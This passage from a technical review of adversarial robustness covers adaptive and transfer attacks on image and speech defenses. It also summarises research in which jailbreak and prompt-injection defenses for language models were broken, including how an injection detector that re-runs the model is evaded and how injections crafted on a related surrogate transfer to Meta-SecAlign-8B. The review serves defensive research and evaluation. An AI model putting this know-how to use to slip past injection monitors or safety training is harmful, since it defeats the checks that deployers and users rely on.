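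Researchers soon adopted adaptive tests, but the tests were often poor. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no new defenses came with such tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose 13 defenses from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one well below what its designers had claimed. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack would have worked on all 13.

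A same-recipe surrogate is therefore only the first thing to try. Depending on the defense, an attacker might do better with several surrogates, a reversed change or a new first layer, all discussed in earlier sections.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. The designers had trained on attacks that often failed to find adversarial examples, so the models didn't learn to resist stronger attacks. TransferBreaker does reasonably well here, since its error rate under white-box attack was about the same as that of ordinary adversarial fine-tuning.

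### Twelve defenses for language models

The same problem has returned with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks, which get a model to produce content it should refuse, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in text the model is asked to process. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. These included attacks found by automated search, by reinforcement learning and by more than 500 people in an online contest.

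Three of the defenses train the model on examples of attacks, much as PubDef and Base-AFT do. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on a fixed set of prompt injections, but the new attack succeeded 96 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image models, where training on attacks prepared in advance failed once attackers adapted, and only training on attacks crafted against the current model gave meaningful robustness. PubDef and Base-AFT use attacks from fixed public models, so they belong with the methods that failed, although their designers assume an attacker who can't query the model at length.

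These attackers worked on the defended systems directly rather than through surrogates, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well attacks transfer. One result, on the prompt injection defense MELON, does measure what an attacker gains from knowing the method. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model tries to take the same actions again, MELON flags the text as containing a hidden instruction. The defense relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run.

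An attack designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent with full knowledge of the paper and code. Knowing the defense added 19 points, so most of the attack's success didn't depend on it. The attack's search could try many candidates, which partly makes up for not knowing the defense. Someone attacking a fine-tuned model without any queries can't do this, and probably gains more from learning how the defense works.

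### Private data, random seeds and keys as legitimate secrets

Defenders can reply that every secure system has a secret, and that the critics' own rules allow one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* requires that the defender be able to replace the secret efficiently if it leaks, and that an attacker be unable to extract any information about it by querying the system.

Private training data is hard to replace after a leak, and it added little protection in the speech experiments.

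A random seed is easier to replace, since the defender can retrain the model with another. But the Magika researchers overcame a secret seed by averaging over enough surrogate models. Their secret choice of input bytes also failed, because queries helped the attacker narrow down the settings.

A key is the best candidate for a secret that a defense can depend on. AprilPyone and Kiya cite the same two conditions in support of their keyed defense, arguing that the defender can replace the key by retraining and that an attacker can't extract it from the training data or the model. Replacing the key is possible but slow, since the defender has to fine-tune the model again. Preventing extraction matters less than it seems to, because attackers who stole the weights trained a substitute layer without needing the key, and a guessed key was enough against the LoRA models.

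The other reply is that a defense that takes few resources can protect against low-effort attacks at scale, such as one adversarial example that works on every copy of a product. *Sitatapatra* (2019) makes this case for building keys into image networks so that adversarial examples for a network with one key don't work on a network with another. It also says that a separate key for each unit would be impractical for devices that sell for a few dollars.

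Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reject the amount of computation an attack takes as a measure of robustness. They say a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues similarly don't consider a defense robust if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. They do accept defenses that, like good ciphers, would take more computation to break than anyone has.

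The two sides are partly answering different questions. A robustness test should show whether an attack exists, and limiting the attacker's computation can cause the test to miss one. An organization deciding what to deploy also cares how many people could carry out the attack and whether they would bother. A defense that stops everyone who only downloads the base model is still useful, as long as its owner doesn't claim that it stops all attackers.

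A same-recipe surrogate takes about as much training as the derivative did. Once the attacker has trained it, they can attack any number of recordings, and perhaps other derivatives of the same base. The defender can't make the surrogate require more training without doing more training too. A good key shifts this balance in the defender's favor. Gmail's key took Google one round of training, and an attacker with hundreds of surrogates still mostly failed.

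### What it costs to disclose a defense

An attacker might learn that a defense exists without learning how it works. Fenaux and colleagues studied this case in a November 2025 comparison of transfer attacks on 181 image models. They used 18 models as surrogates and the other 163 as targets, and limited pixel changes to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

The table shows error rates, in percent, averaged over the nine attacks. For each dataset, the defended surrogate is the defended model with median robustness.

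| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98 | 77.41 | 26.83 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.28 | 14.82 | 21.28 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22 | 57.43 | 32.38 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.34 | 30.04 | 32.56 |

On average, attacks again did more damage when the surrogate matched the target. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, a defended surrogate added 9.00 points of error, compared with 2.54 for an undefended one. The defenses were still well worth having, since even the matched attack left defended models far more accurate than undefended ones.

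Some attacks didn't follow the pattern. BIA and SSAH, the two weakest overall, worked better against defended ImageNet models when they used undefended surrogates. On CIFAR-10, SSAH worked better against undefended models when it used defended surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues also tried ten defended surrogates from across the range of robustness and found no strong correlation between a surrogate's robustness and attack success.

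They then treated the choice of models as a game in which the attacker picks a defended or undefended surrogate and the defender picks a defended or undefended target. The table shows the target's error rate on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

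A defender who has to announce the choice of model should pick the defended one. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41 percent. A defender who can keep the choice secret does slightly better by using the undefended model for a random 21.53 percent of images and the defended model for the rest. The expected error is then 36.07 percent whether the attacker's surrogate is undefended (0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 30.01) or defended. Announcing the choice therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

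Fenaux and colleagues repeated this for all nine attacks on both datasets. Disclosure left the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, but never by more than 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, disclosure did not hurt the defender on CIFAR-10 and left it 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet.

They conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but the game supports a narrower claim. In the game, a defender who discloses can announce only one fixed choice, so disclosure can never help, and it hurts only where switching at random would have been better. The defender in the example could publish the 21.53 percent figure and lose nothing, because the expected error is 36.07 percent whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The defender only needs to hide which model will handle a particular image.

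Random switching would also be risky in practice. The game allows only one attempt, but an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly would reach the undefended model after about five tries on average.

Secrecy helps more against an attacker who assumes that the target has no defense. Using an undefended surrogate, this attacker causes 30.01 percent error in the example above. Learning about the defense would raise that to 36.41 percent, and on CIFAR-10 the error from the same attack would rise from 15.68 to 29.47 percent. But a thoughtful attacker would guess that a valuable model has a defense, and the best strategy in the example already uses a defended surrogate about 95 percent of the time.

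Revealing that a defense exists therefore seems to help an attacker little. Publishing the recipe could help much more if the defense has no key, because the attacker can then train a close copy. The defended surrogates in this study were public models with various defenses, and none shared a base with the target as a same-recipe surrogate does.

The study's larger lesson may be that transfer attacks should also be tested with defended surrogates. Researchers usually use only undefended ones, but allowing defended ones raised the error rate under the attacker's best strategy by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet.

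### Adversarially trained models as surrogates

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa found in *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) that adversarially trained surrogates worked better than ordinary ones, whether or not the target had a defense. They tested transfer on ImageNet with only some of their 36 architectures. Four small architectures served as surrogates and eight mostly larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked images, so lower figures mean better attacks.

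| Surrogate | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Both studies found that adversarially trained or otherwise defended surrogates work better against defended targets. Their results differ for ordinary targets, where Fenaux and colleagues found undefended surrogates much more effective. Several differences in method could explain this. Awad and colleagues used a single attack and allowed changes of 16/255, four times the limit Fenaux and colleagues used on ImageNet. They also trained their robust models against changes of only 2/255, so these surrogates may have stayed closer to ordinary models.

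One of the exceptions in the November study fits that last explanation. The LGV attack first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate. Even with the median defended surrogate, it caused 91.89 percent error on undefended CIFAR-10 models. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removes some of the surrogate's robustness.

The large changes also make the adversarially trained targets look especially weak. None of the 36 was more than about 25 percent accurate under white-box attacks of 5/255, so none could be expected to withstand a good attack at 16/255. The comparison between surrogates is still informative, because attacks made with ordinary surrogates left these targets 48.09 percent accurate at 16/255.

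Awad and colleagues suggest that robust models rely more on the shapes of objects and less on fine texture, so a change that disrupts one robust model also disrupts others. They support this with maps of which pixels influenced the models' answers, but show only a few examples.

Attacks built on ordinary surrogates also transferred well between closely related architectures, such as the 121-layer and 201-layer versions of DenseNet. A derivative is usually closer to its base than these models are to each other, so an adversarially trained surrogate may add little to what the base already provides against an undefended derivative. The owner of an adversarially fine-tuned derivative has more reason for concern, because ordinary public models may not be the most dangerous surrogates. Publishing a robust model may also give attackers a better tool against other people's robust models.

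### Transfer between defended language models

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) contains a result close to a same-recipe test for language models. (This is not the Yang who worked on DVERGE.) The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. The surrogate was a version of Llama 3 trained with an earlier form of the same defense. Prompt injections crafted on the surrogate succeeded on the target 63.9 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 57.2 to 70.2). Those crafted on surrogates based on two other model families, Mistral and Qwen, succeeded 0 percent of the time.

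The attack's strength mattered as much as the choice of surrogate. A standard attack on the same Llama surrogate also transferred 0 percent of the time, so a defender who tried only that attack would have missed the weakness.

Keeping the model family secret therefore seems more useful here than it was for images, where adversarially trained surrogates worked across quite different architectures. But the Llama surrogate and target had the same type of defense as well as the same model family, and the main transfer results don't separate the effects of the two. Using the undefended Llama model as the surrogate would show how much the attacker gained by copying the defense.

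Researchers are also studying the threat from the base model itself. *One Leak Away: How Pretrained Model Exposure Amplifies Jailbreak Risks in Finetuned LLMs* (2025) considers jailbreaks of models fine-tuned from an exposed one. The clearest 2026 example of training a derivative to resist attacks that use its own base model is TransferBreaker, which works on speech.

Applying that training to text would take much more computation. Base-AFT crafts each adversarial recording in ten gradient steps. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a common gradient-based attack on language models, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a string of only 20 tokens. A defender could craft the examples on the frozen base in advance and reuse them, as PubDef does. But MetaSecAlign and similar defenses also trained on fixed collections of attacks and failed to generalize beyond them, so the defender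 would probably need to keep generating new attacks against the derivative as it trained.
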